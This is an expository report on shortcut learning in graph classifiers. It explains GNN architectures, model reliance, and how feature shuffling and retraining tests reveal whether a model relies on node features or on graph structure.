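# Shortcut learning in graph classifiers and how feature shuffling and edge perturbation test what a model uses

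## Graph classifiers and the problem of shortcuts

A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to a whole graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Chemists use graph classifiers to predict whether a molecule is toxic, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other graph classifiers sort proteins by function, or use the pattern of accounts that shared a news story to predict whether the story is false. Each node usually has node features, which are numbers such as a code for the type of atom or an encoding of a user's profile. Everything else about the graph, including its edges and its number of nodes, is its structure.

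A toxicity model with a high test score may have learned something about how atoms fit together, or it may just count atoms of one element. The score does not show which. Researchers use two kinds of test to find out. Feature shuffling reassigns the node features at random and leaves the edges alone, while edge perturbation deletes, adds or rewires edges and leaves the features alone. If accuracy falls, the model was presumably using something that the change destroyed. That inference is less reliable than it looks, for reasons that depend on what a graph classifier computes.

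### A graph of five nodes

Two arrays describe a graph with *n* nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has *n* rows and *n* columns, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if an edge joins nodes *i* and *j*, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row for each node. Take five nodes with the edges 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, and give each node a single number as its feature:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\\1&0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0\\0&1&1&0&1\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\2\\3\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

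Nodes 2, 3 and 4 form a triangle, node 1 is connected only to node 2, and node 5 only to node 4. The degree of a node is its number of edges, so nodes 1 to 5 have degrees 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1. The numbering is arbitrary, so a classifier should give the same answer if someone renumbers the nodes. The models below therefore use operations that ignore order, such as sums and means.

Most graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), in which each node repeatedly updates its vector from those of its neighbours. This is message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round *k* of it as two steps:

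$$a_v^{(k)}=\text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\right),\qquad h_v^{(k)}=\text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v$ is the current vector of node *v*, which starts out as its row of $X$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The simplest choice is to add a node's value to those of its neighbours. Node 1 has the value 1 and one neighbour with the value 1, so it gets 2. Node 2 adds its own 1 to the 1, 2 and 3 around it and gets 7. Node 3 gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, node 4 gets 3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6, and node 5 gets 0 + 3 = 3. A second round starts from 2, 7, 6, 6 and 3. Node 1 then gets 2 + 7 = 9, which includes the feature of node 4, two edges away. A real network would also multiply by learned weights and apply a nonlinear function in each round.

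To label the whole graph, the model has to combine five node vectors into one, a step called pooling. After one round, sum pooling gives 24, mean pooling gives 4.8 and maximum pooling gives 7. A small final network then maps the pooled vector to a label.

In one round of adding, each feature counts once for its own node and once more for every edge at that node. The total of 24 is therefore the sum of each feature multiplied by one more than its node's degree. If the edge between nodes 4 and 5 is moved to join nodes 1 and 5, the total drops to 22, although no feature has changed. The total combines features and structure, so nobody could tell from it alone how much each contributed.

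### Four update rules, and a model without edges

Four architectures appear often in this field, and they differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours' values. Three of them were originally designed for single nodes, and adding a pooling step turns them into graph classifiers.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its rule is

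$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ stacks all node vectors at layer *l*, $\tilde A$ is $A$ with a self-connection added at every node, $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees, $W^{(l)}$ holds learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In words, node *v* adds up its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, after dividing each by $\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$, the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees plus one. A neighbour with many edges therefore counts for less. With weights and nonlinearity left out, node 2 in the example gets 1/√8 + 1/4 + 2/√12 + 3/4, or about 1.93.

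Many later descriptions, including that of Xu and colleagues, simplify this to a plain mean over the node and its neighbours, which would give node 2 the value 1.75. If every feature in the example is set to 1, the plain mean returns 1 at every node, but Kipf and Welling's rule returns about 0.85 at node 1 and 1.14 at node 2. Its output therefore contains some information about node degrees even when the features contain none.

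GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, keeps a node's own vector apart from the average of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\left(W^{(k)}\cdot\text{CONCAT}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{MEAN}\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Node 2 averages the values 1, 2 and 3 to get 2, and places that beside its own value, 1. Learned weights then determine how much each number counts. The original method averages over a random sample of neighbours, not all of them, to keep the amount of computation predictable. Variants of it replace the mean with a maximum or a small recurrent network.

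In a graph attention network (GAT) the weights of the average are themselves learned. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score for each neighbour from the two nodes' vectors, then normalise the scores:

$$e_{vu}=\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf a^{\top}(Wh_v\,\Vert\,Wh_u)\right),\qquad \alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w}\exp(e_{vw})},\qquad h_v'=\sigma\left(\sum_u\alpha_{vu}Wh_u\right)$$

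The sums run over the neighbours of *v* and *v* itself, $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end, and $\mathbf a$ is a learned vector. The attention weights $\alpha$ are positive and add up to one, so before the weight matrix and nonlinearity are applied, node 2's new value lies between 1 and 3, the smallest and largest values around it. Equal attention gives 1.75. Attention of 0.6 on node 4, 0.2 on node 3 and 0.1 on each of the others gives 2.4. A GAT therefore passes the features along the edges and also uses them to set how much each edge counts.

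The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues introduced, goes back to adding:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\text{MLP}^{(k)}\left((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The number $\epsilon$ is either learned or fixed at zero. If it is zero and the network in front is removed, this is the calculation done by hand above, and node 2 gets 7. A sum has the advantage of preserving counts. Neighbours with the values 1 and 2 have the same mean and the same maximum as neighbours with the values 1, 1, 2 and 2, but the sums are 3 and 6. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test is a classical procedure for telling graphs apart. Xu and colleagues proved that a GIN can separate any two graphs that this test separates, and that no message-passing network of this kind can separate two graphs that the test cannot.

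The "MLP" in that formula is a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network of stacked layers that does not use a graph's edges. It can also serve on its own as a baseline. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) compares GNNs with structure-agnostic baselines, which receive the node features but no edges. For most of the chemical datasets, the baseline sums the features of all nodes, which counts the atoms of each type, and feeds the counts to an MLP. For social networks, it passes each node's features through a small network before summing and classifying. In the five-node example, the sum of the raw features is 7 wherever the edges are placed.

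The term "structure-agnostic" is slightly too strong for a baseline that uses sum pooling, because its output can depend on the size of the graph. If every node in a five-node graph has the constant feature 1, sum pooling returns 5, the number of nodes, whereas mean pooling returns 1 for a graph of any size.

### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s, is the classic case of getting the right answer for the wrong reason. He answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's posture, which changed involuntarily as the taps reached the right number. Hans got 89 per cent of the answers right when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

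Neural networks do much the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an image classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make a decent guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate while having learned little about pneumonia.

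A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution without using the intended signal, which is the information the task's designers want the model to use. Shortcut learning means learning such a rule. The usual safeguard, a held-out test set, does not protect against this, because a random split of one collection of scans puts the same hospitals' tokens on both sides, and the token rule passes the test as easily as a medical one would. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on fresh data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically. This report uses a slightly wider definition, since a rule can ignore the intended signal long before anyone finds the data that expose it. Both definitions depend on what people intended, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is in the eye of the beholder.

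A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in the data but need not do so elsewhere. *SCL-GNN* (2026) gives an example from node classification, where each label belongs to a single node. The task is to predict which researchers in a collaboration network specialise in AI, and in that network being a student correlates with studying AI. The correlation might not hold at another university.

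A spurious feature can be an edge or a whole node as well as a node feature, as Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*. One of their test sets turns images of handwritten digits into graphs, with patches of the image as nodes, and colours the patches in two corners according to the digit. They trained all four of the architectures above on these graphs, where the models could learn from either the digits' shapes or the corner colours, and tested them on digits with randomised corner colours. GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT scored between 23 and 32 per cent, where guessing among ten digits would give 10, and GIN did far worse.

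### What graphs add to the difficulty

A person who knew about the metal token in the X-rays could point to it, but a shortcut in a graph is harder to point to. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) observe that graph datasets combine two modes of information, the structure and the node features, and that both should be relevant to the task in a good benchmark. When either mode alone can predict the label, one classifier may use the structure and another the features, yet both may reach the same accuracy.

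The intended signal and the shortcut can each depend on both node features and graph structure. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. The intended cue is a chemical group, nitrogen dioxide, made of a nitrogen atom and two oxygens. If most of the mutation-causing molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, a model can rely on the rings instead. Both cues consist of specific atoms in a specific arrangement, so scrambling either the atom types or the bonds damages both.

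Node features can also contain structural information. Many social-network datasets have no node features, and a GNN needs some to run, so researchers add them. They often use each node's degree, as Errica and colleagues did in one of their two settings for social graphs. The degree is computed from the edges but stored in $X$, so it remains unchanged if someone later removes the edges from $A$.

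The number of nodes, the number of edges and the average degree all count as structure under the definition above, but people rarely have such simple properties in mind when they speak of structure. A chemist who hopes that a model has learned molecular structure means more than telling big molecules from small ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs*, gave a small MLP only the average degree of each graph. On IMDB-B, a benchmark of graphs that link actors who appeared in the same films, it reached 70.6 per cent accuracy, against 70.8 for a GIN given every edge. On REDDIT-B, which consists of online discussions, the MLP reached 58.3 per cent and the GIN 89.1, so average degree does not work as well on every dataset. Von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets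 Using Graph Invariants*, treat such quantities as confounders. Before they tested whether finer structural measurements could tell which of two molecular datasets a graph came from, they matched the graphs on number of nodes, number of edges and the spread of degrees, because size alone would have revealed the source of many of them.

A GNN may use a graph's edges even when they carry no useful information. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) reports experiments in which GNNs overfitted to the graph structure and lost accuracy, although they were able to ignore it. The paper also proves that even unlimited training data does not guarantee a solution that ignores the graph.

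Comparing a GNN with a structure-agnostic baseline also doesn't fully show which information the GNN uses. A GNN that clearly beats the baseline very probably uses the edges. If it only matches the baseline, Errica and colleagues see two possible explanations, that the task does not need the edges or that the GNN has failed to exploit them. A third is that the GNN does use the edges, but for information that the features would have supplied anyway. The baseline cannot distinguish between these explanations because it is a different model, trained separately, and its score is more informative about the dataset than about the GNN. Feature shuffling and edge perturbation are meant to test which information the GNN's own predictions depend on.

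## What it means for a model to use a signal

When people say that a toxicity model uses a molecule's bonds, they may mean that the bonds contain information about toxicity (availability), that this model's predictions depend on the bonds (reliance), or that its designers wanted it to base its predictions on the bonds (intention). People often infer one of these from another, but one can be true when another is false.

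### Availability, reliance and intention

A signal can be available to a model that does not rely on it. For example, if molecules are toxic at both very low and very high values of some feature, that feature may predict toxicity well, but a linear model can make little use of it. A model may also encode information it does not need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that when models turn sentences into vectors, those vectors can encode linguistic properties that the model's task does not require. Likewise, being able to read a property off a GNN's node vectors does not show that the GNN relies on it.

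A model can also rely on something that contains no information about the label. In one experiment in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, the label depended only on the sum of the node features, and a virtual coin flip determined whether each pair of nodes was joined. The same GNN reached 97.5 per cent accuracy when trained without edges and 94.5 per cent when trained with them. The second model evidently relied on the random edges.

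Whether a model should rely on a signal depends on the task. A molecule's molar mass depends on its atoms and not on how they are joined, so a model that predicts mass is right to ignore every edge. A toxicity model that ignores every edge may be missing information it needs. It can be hard to tell which signal a model has learned to use. *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us* (2026) describes a toxicity GNN with a pooling step that learns how much weight to give each atom. The pooling step gave a weight of 0.62 to the atoms of a carboxyl group, which was the right group to emphasize. But the vectors of those atoms still consisted mostly of information about rings, because rings and toxicity were correlated in the training data. Message passing had mixed in the ring information before pooling began, so the weights alone would have made the model look better than it was.

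### Frozen models and retrained models

In a frozen-model test, researchers train a model on intact data, fix its weights and perturb only the test data. Any change in its predictions is due to the perturbation, so the test shows what that particular model relies on. In a retraining test, they perturb both the training and test data and train a new model. If the new model does well, the perturbed data still contain enough information to predict the label. If it does badly, either the information is gone or this kind of model could not extract it. The RINGS framework of Coupette and colleagues uses retraining because it is meant to evaluate datasets.

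The standard frozen-model measure is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. It compares the error after permutation with the error before:

$$\text{importance}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi})\big)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $L$ is the error on one example, and $x_i^{\pi}$ is example *i* with the feature of interest replaced by its value in another randomly chosen example. Shuffling the feature this way keeps its overall spread of values but breaks its link to the label.

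Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the corresponding ratio model reliance. For a graph classifier that receives edges $A$ and features $X$, with two graphs *a* and *b* drawn independently, it becomes

$$\text{MR}(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}=\frac{\mathbb E\,L\big(y^{(b)},\,f(A^{(b)},X^{(a)})\big)}{\mathbb E\,L\big(y^{(b)},\,f(A^{(b)},X^{(b)})\big)}$$

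A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the features makes no difference to the error, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model has learned a relation the wrong way round. The same difference in error can also give different ratios, since a ten-point rise is a ratio of 3 if the error starts at 5 per cent but 1.5 if it starts at 20 per cent. Graphs with different numbers of nodes cannot simply exchange feature matrices, which is one reason why several versions of the shuffle exist.

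Model reliance describes one model, but Fisher and colleagues point out that many models may fit the same data about equally well while depending on quite different variables. They therefore also consider the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within some margin of a reference model's. If the lowest reliance is large, every good model of that type must depend on the variable. One can drop the variable with little increase in error if the highest reliance is small. They worked out how to compute this range for linear and kernel models, but left it as an open problem for neural networks. A frozen-model test on a single GNN therefore gives one value in the range, but not the range's width.

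### Two copies of one feature

The range can be very wide indeed. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the data contain two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are both exact copies of it. Consider models of the form

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

On intact data the copies agree, so *f* equals *y* and the error is zero for any *w*. Permuting $x_1$ replaces it with a random +1 or −1. Half of the time this changes $x_1$ by 2 and the prediction by 2*w*, so the mean squared error is ½ × 4*w*² = 2*w*². Permuting $x_2$ likewise gives 2(1 − *w*)². If the same permutation applies to both copies, they still agree with each other but match the label only half of the time, and the error is 2 for every model.

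| Model | Error after permuting copy 1 | Error after permuting copy 2 | Error after permuting both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only (*w* = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two (*w* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ (*w* = 3) | 18 | 8 | 2 |

A retraining test gives a different result. If copy 1 is scrambled in the training data as well, the new model learns to use copy 2 and its error is zero. Destroying one copy therefore does not raise a retrained model's error, but it can raise a frozen model's error by anywhere from 0 to 18 or more. Both results are correct, because the label information is still available and the model with *w* = 1 did depend on copy 1.

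Even when both copies are scrambled, the two tests measure different losses. The frozen model still predicts +1 or −1 and has an error of 2, partly because it relies on a signal that is now noise. A retrained model has no signal that predicts the label, so it learns to predict 0 every time and has an error of 1.

Measuring accuracy instead of squared error can conceal how much weight the model gives each copy. If the predicted label is the sign of *f* and *w* is 0.6, permuting copy 1 lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, because copy 1 has the larger weight and determines the sign whenever the copies disagree. Permuting copy 2 leaves accuracy at 100 per cent. From the accuracies alone, the model would appear to ignore copy 2, which has 40 per cent of the weight.

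Something similar happens in graph datasets that use node degrees as features. A model retrained without the edges can still get the degrees from $X$, so its performance may not drop, while a frozen GNN that had counted neighbours could do badly once the edges are removed.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The error of 18 in the table is suspect because it comes entirely from test cases in which the two copies disagree. The training data contains no such cases, so the model was never trained to handle them sensibly.

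The main objection to frozen-model tests is that permuting a feature can force the model to extrapolate, so the resulting error may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the loss of information. Hooker and Mentch (2019) make this case in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. For example, if a medical model receives both sex and pregnancy status, permuting pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. To test the effect, they simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models because they extrapolate linearly and the true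 relationship was linear.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the mechanism in a smaller simulation, where the outcome depended only on $x_1$ and an irrelevant feature, $x_2$, was strongly correlated with $x_1$. Almost all the data lay along a diagonal, where both features were low or both were high. A random forest learned the right pattern near the diagonal. In the empty corners, each tree's prediction came from whichever part of the data its splits happened to reach, so the forest's output there varied with $x_2$. Permutation moved many test points into those corners, which made $x_2$ appear important. Neural networks had a different problem. Their predictions in the corners varied greatly from one training run to the next.

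If a model's output changes with $x_2$, the function it computes depends on $x_2$. This matters to anyone who plans to run the model on unusual inputs. But a claim about shortcuts usually concerns how the model gets its answers on real data, and hardly any real data falls in the corners.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant value. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the intact images to 0.5 per cent on the degraded ones. When they trained the same architecture afresh on the degraded images, it reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because the degraded images were unlike any it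 had seen.

This problem is probably worse for graphs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of MUTAG, a collection of molecules, where deleting edges means deleting chemical bonds and can leave fragments unlike the molecules in the training set. *GInX-Eval* (2023) argues that the risk is larger for graphs than for images because graphs are discrete. One can dim a pixel slightly but can only keep or delete a bond. Shuffling atom types can also produce molecules unlike those in the training set, such as one in which a hydrogen atom has four bonds.

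The theory in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* provides an example simple enough to work through. A GNN with one linear layer and sum pooling computes

$$f(A,X)=w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i \deg(i)\,x_i$$

where the weights $w_1$ apply to a node's own features and $w_2$ to those of its neighbours. If every node in every training graph has three edges, the second sum is just three times the first, and the edges add nothing to the features. The paper proves that a network of this kind, trained by gradient descent until it fits the data perfectly, nevertheless ends up with $w_2=3w_1$. Each node's features then count 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 times.

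Deleting every edge from the test graphs reduces all scores to a tenth of their size. Their signs stay the same, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change. But if a perturbation removes all the edges of some nodes and leaves others with three, the isolated nodes count once and the others ten times. This shifts the balance between them and can flip labels. A partial deletion can therefore lower accuracy more than a total one, even though the edges never contained any information about the label. The drop in accuracy shows that the model's function involves the edges, but it does not show that the model learned something useful from the graph's structure.

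### Retraining, conditional permutation and their costs

One of the two common replies to the extrapolation objection is to retrain the model on perturbed inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues built their remove-and-retrain benchmark (ROAR) on this idea. To evaluate a method that ranks pixels by importance, they remove the highest-ranked pixels, train a new model, and see how far accuracy falls. In a check on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, they removed the uninformative features first. The frozen model's accuracy soon fell anyway, while the retrained model's accuracy did not fall until all the uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, had gone.

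The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that accuracy may not fall until every one of a set of redundant features has been removed. Fisher and colleagues use a separate term, algorithm reliance, for comparisons between a model trained with a variable and one trained without it. Such a comparison measures a property of the training procedure and the data, not how much either model relies on the variable.

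Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a retraining score can vary widely for reasons unrelated to any particular model. They erased half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the erased half consisted of scattered pixels and 28 per cent when it was a single rectangle. They chose the locations at random in both cases, without reference to any model, so the difference came entirely from how much label information each pattern left behind. Similarly, deleting a tenth of a graph's edges at random may remove much more or much less information than deleting all the edges in one region.

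The other reply is to permute conditionally, replacing a feature only with values that are plausible given everything else. Pregnancy status would then be swapped only among women. One method is to predict the feature from the other features, permute only the prediction errors, and add them back. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that even this can produce points outside the range of the data. Their remedy is to convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank before permuting, and to convert back afterwards. They prove that the new points then follow the same distribution as the originals if the converted features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Atom types and bonds are unlikely to meet that condition, so a conditional shuffle for molecules needs some other model of which atoms can go where.

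Conditional permutation also measures something different, the model's dependence on information unique to a feature. In the example with two copies, the only plausible value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is the value it already has, so a conditional permutation changes nothing. Both copies therefore get an importance of zero in every model, including the model that uses only $x_1$. Hooker and Mentch found that conditional permutation and several forms of retraining all reduced the importance of correlated features in this way. They recommend removing or permuting suspected correlated features as a group and then retraining.

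Both replies need a second model, either of the labels or of how the inputs depend on each other. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) make this point in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, which ends "there is no free variable importance". Some graph researchers have looked for a compromise. According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), GInX-Eval retrains on the perturbed graphs, while other methods randomise the deletions or fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and makes the perturbed graphs more familiar to the model, but it has the same drawback as retraining, to a smaller degree.

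Neither test replaces the other, so it makes sense to run both. If the frozen model fails and the retrained one does well, the original model may have relied on a signal for which the data contain a substitute, or it may just have performed poorly on unusual inputs. Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in data on hourly bicycle rentals, where temperature seemed important in a frozen random forest but quite unimportant after retraining. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, so a conditional permutation would be the natural next step. If both models fail, the perturbation has probably destroyed information that the original model needed. If the frozen model is unaffected and the retrained one does worse, that points to a failure of training, because the original weights still work on the perturbed data and the information must therefore be there.

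### When weight predicts toxicity

Neither kind of test can settle what counts as the intended signal, and researchers define "spurious correlation" in different ways. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was harmful, or was one a human would not use. For example, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, apply the term to correlations that tend to change when the data distribution shifts.

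These definitions can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, and one could predict tides quite well from the brightness of the night.

A signal is redundant if the other inputs already supply its information, as with either copy in the example above. A redundant signal can still be intended, since the designers might have wanted both copies. An unintended signal can also reflect a real cause.

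Molecular weight shows how difficult it can be to tell these apart. Suppose a GNN predicts toxicity largely by adding up the weights of the atoms, which requires no edges, and its designers had hoped that it would recognise reactive chemical groups. There is a plausible causal story in the model's favour. Heavy molecules do not easily accumulate in the body because their size hinders passage through lipid membranes, according to *A Decision Analytic Approach to Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization*. Toxicologists have long applied a version of this to skin allergies, in the form of a rule that chemicals above 500 daltons do not cause them. (A hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton.)

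Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014*, checked the rule against chemicals registered in the European Union and found 49 exceptions. The proportion of chemicals that caused allergies fell gradually as weight increased. Even the best single threshold, 309 daltons, scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups. The researchers suggest that weight may have little to do with penetrating the skin, and that there may be fewer reactive molecules at higher weights.

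Whether the GNN's signal is valid depends on which explanation is right. If size keeps heavy molecules out of the body, weight is a good proxy for a real cause, and the model has found a signal that is unintended but causally valid. Weight and size are related because both depend on the molecule's atoms, and that relation should hold for new chemicals too. If reactivity is the real cause, a model that can recognise reactive groups doesn't need weight, and relying on weight would lead to errors on a family of heavy, reactive chemicals. If the training data include many toxic compounds from one heavy family by chance, the correlation is entirely spurious.

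The units used for dose can even make a toxicity label depend on molecular weight. Batke, Gütlein and colleagues (2016), in *Innovative Strategies to Develop Chemical Categories*, converted doses from mass to moles, a count of molecules, because toxic effects depend on how many molecules reach their target. A hundred milligrams of a substance that weighs 500 grams per mole contains a fifth as many molecules as a hundred milligrams of one that weighs 100. If "toxic" meant harmful below a fixed number of milligrams, substances with heavier molecules would look safer for that reason alone.

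A frozen-model test could show that the GNN relies on weight, and a retraining test could show whether other inputs can replace it. Testing whether the relation is causal would require different data, such as chemicals with the same reactive groups and different weights. Even a causal relation would not hold in every setting, since an injected chemical does not have to cross the skin. Whether relying on weight is a shortcut also depends on what the designers want the model to do. It may be appropriate for predicting which products will cause rashes, but it is a shortcut if the goal is to find reactive groups.

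## Feature shuffling and what each version leaves intact

If a toxicity model just adds up the weights of a molecule's atoms, swapping atoms within the molecule changes neither the total nor the prediction. Swapping them with atoms from other molecules usually changes the total. Researchers call both operations feature shuffling, so a finding that shuffling didn't change a model's predictions means little unless the reader knows which version they used.

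### Six operations on the feature matrix

Shuffling within a graph puts the rows of $X$ in random order and leaves $A$ alone. Zhou et al. (2022), in *Data Augmentation on Graphs*, write it as

$$\hat X=X[\text{idx},:],\qquad \text{idx}=\text{Randperm}(n)$$

where Randperm(*n*) is a random ordering of the *n* nodes. In the earlier graph of five nodes, one such shuffle swaps the features of nodes 4 and 5, which turns the column 1, 1, 2, 3, 0 into 1, 1, 2, 0, 3. The procedure in *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) is adjustable. It picks a set percentage of the nodes at random and shuffles only their rows, so one can watch accuracy change as the shuffle gets stronger.

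Shuffling across the dataset stacks the feature matrices of all graphs into one matrix, permutes its rows and splits it at the original boundaries. Each graph keeps its number of nodes, but its feature vectors can come from any graph in the dataset.

Within-class shuffling permutes node features separately for each label. In graph classification, such as predicting whether molecules are toxic, it shuffles atom features among the toxic molecules and separately among the non-toxic ones. In node classification, it shuffles features only among nodes with the same label.

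The remaining three operations replace the features. The first substitutes random noise, usually a vector as long as the original with every entry drawn from a normal distribution. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, instead use a single random number between −1 and 1, and this difference matters. The second gives every node the same constant, which Liu and colleagues set to 1. Coupette and colleagues define their version with zeros but could not train GNNs on it, because weights applied to zero inputs receive no gradient. For the third, Liu and colleagues replace each node's features with a code for its degree.

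| Operation on $X$ | Number of nodes | Edges | Graph's collection of feature vectors | Link between features and label | Link between features and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle within a graph (graph labels) | kept | kept | kept | kept | broken |
| Shuffle across the dataset | kept | kept | changed | broken | broken |
| Shuffle within a class (graph labels) | kept | kept | changed | kept, and possibly strengthened | broken |
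| Shuffle within a class (node labels, one graph) | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept only as far as class explains it |
| Replace with noise | kept | kept | lost | broken | broken |
| Replace with a constant | kept | kept | lost | broken | broken |
| Replace with node degree | kept | kept | lost | only through structure | new, since degree depends on position |

No operation in the table changes the number of nodes, so a model with sum pooling may still detect a graph's size from shuffled features.

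Replacing node features with degrees removes the original features but also adds information about the graph's structure. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Positional and Structural Node Features for Graph Neural Networks*, trained GraphSAGE on the MUTAG molecules. With mean aggregation, it reached 71.4 per cent accuracy on the real atom features and 84.4 per cent on degrees. The degrees gave the model structural information that it could not easily compute by averaging, so the higher accuracy does not show that the atom types were useless.

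### Placement and content

A shuffle within a graph cannot affect any model that pools node features without using edges. Such a model has the form $f(X)=\rho\left(\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\right)$, where $\varphi$ is a network applied to each node separately and $\rho$ is the final classifier. For any reordering $\pi$ of the nodes,

$$f(X^{\pi})=\rho\Big(\sum_{i}\varphi(x_{\pi(i)})\Big)=\rho\Big(\sum_{j}\varphi(x_j)\Big)=f(X)$$

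The two sums are equal because $\pi$ includes every node exactly once, so they contain the same terms in a different order. The proof also works for mean and maximum pooling, which ignore order too.

A structure-agnostic baseline therefore scores exactly the same after this shuffle, even though it uses only features. An unchanged score does not show that a model ignores features.

Shuffling features among a graph's nodes can change a GNN's output. In the five-node graph, one round of adding followed by sum pooling gave a total of 24. Swapping the features of nodes 4 and 5 lowers that total to 18, and across all possible shuffles it ranges from 17 to 25, while the plain sum of the features stays at 7. If a frozen GNN loses accuracy when the features in its test graphs are shuffled this way, its predictions depend on which node has which feature vector.

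A GNN that loses no accuracy may still use the edges. A classifier that counted a molecule's oxygen atoms and, separately, its bonds would use both features and structure, but this shuffle would not affect it.

Shuffling features across the dataset tests whether a model relies on which feature vectors a graph contains. A model that stays accurate after shuffling within graphs but fails after shuffling across the dataset probably relies on what the nodes are, not how they are arranged. The toxicity model that adds up atomic weights would show this pattern.

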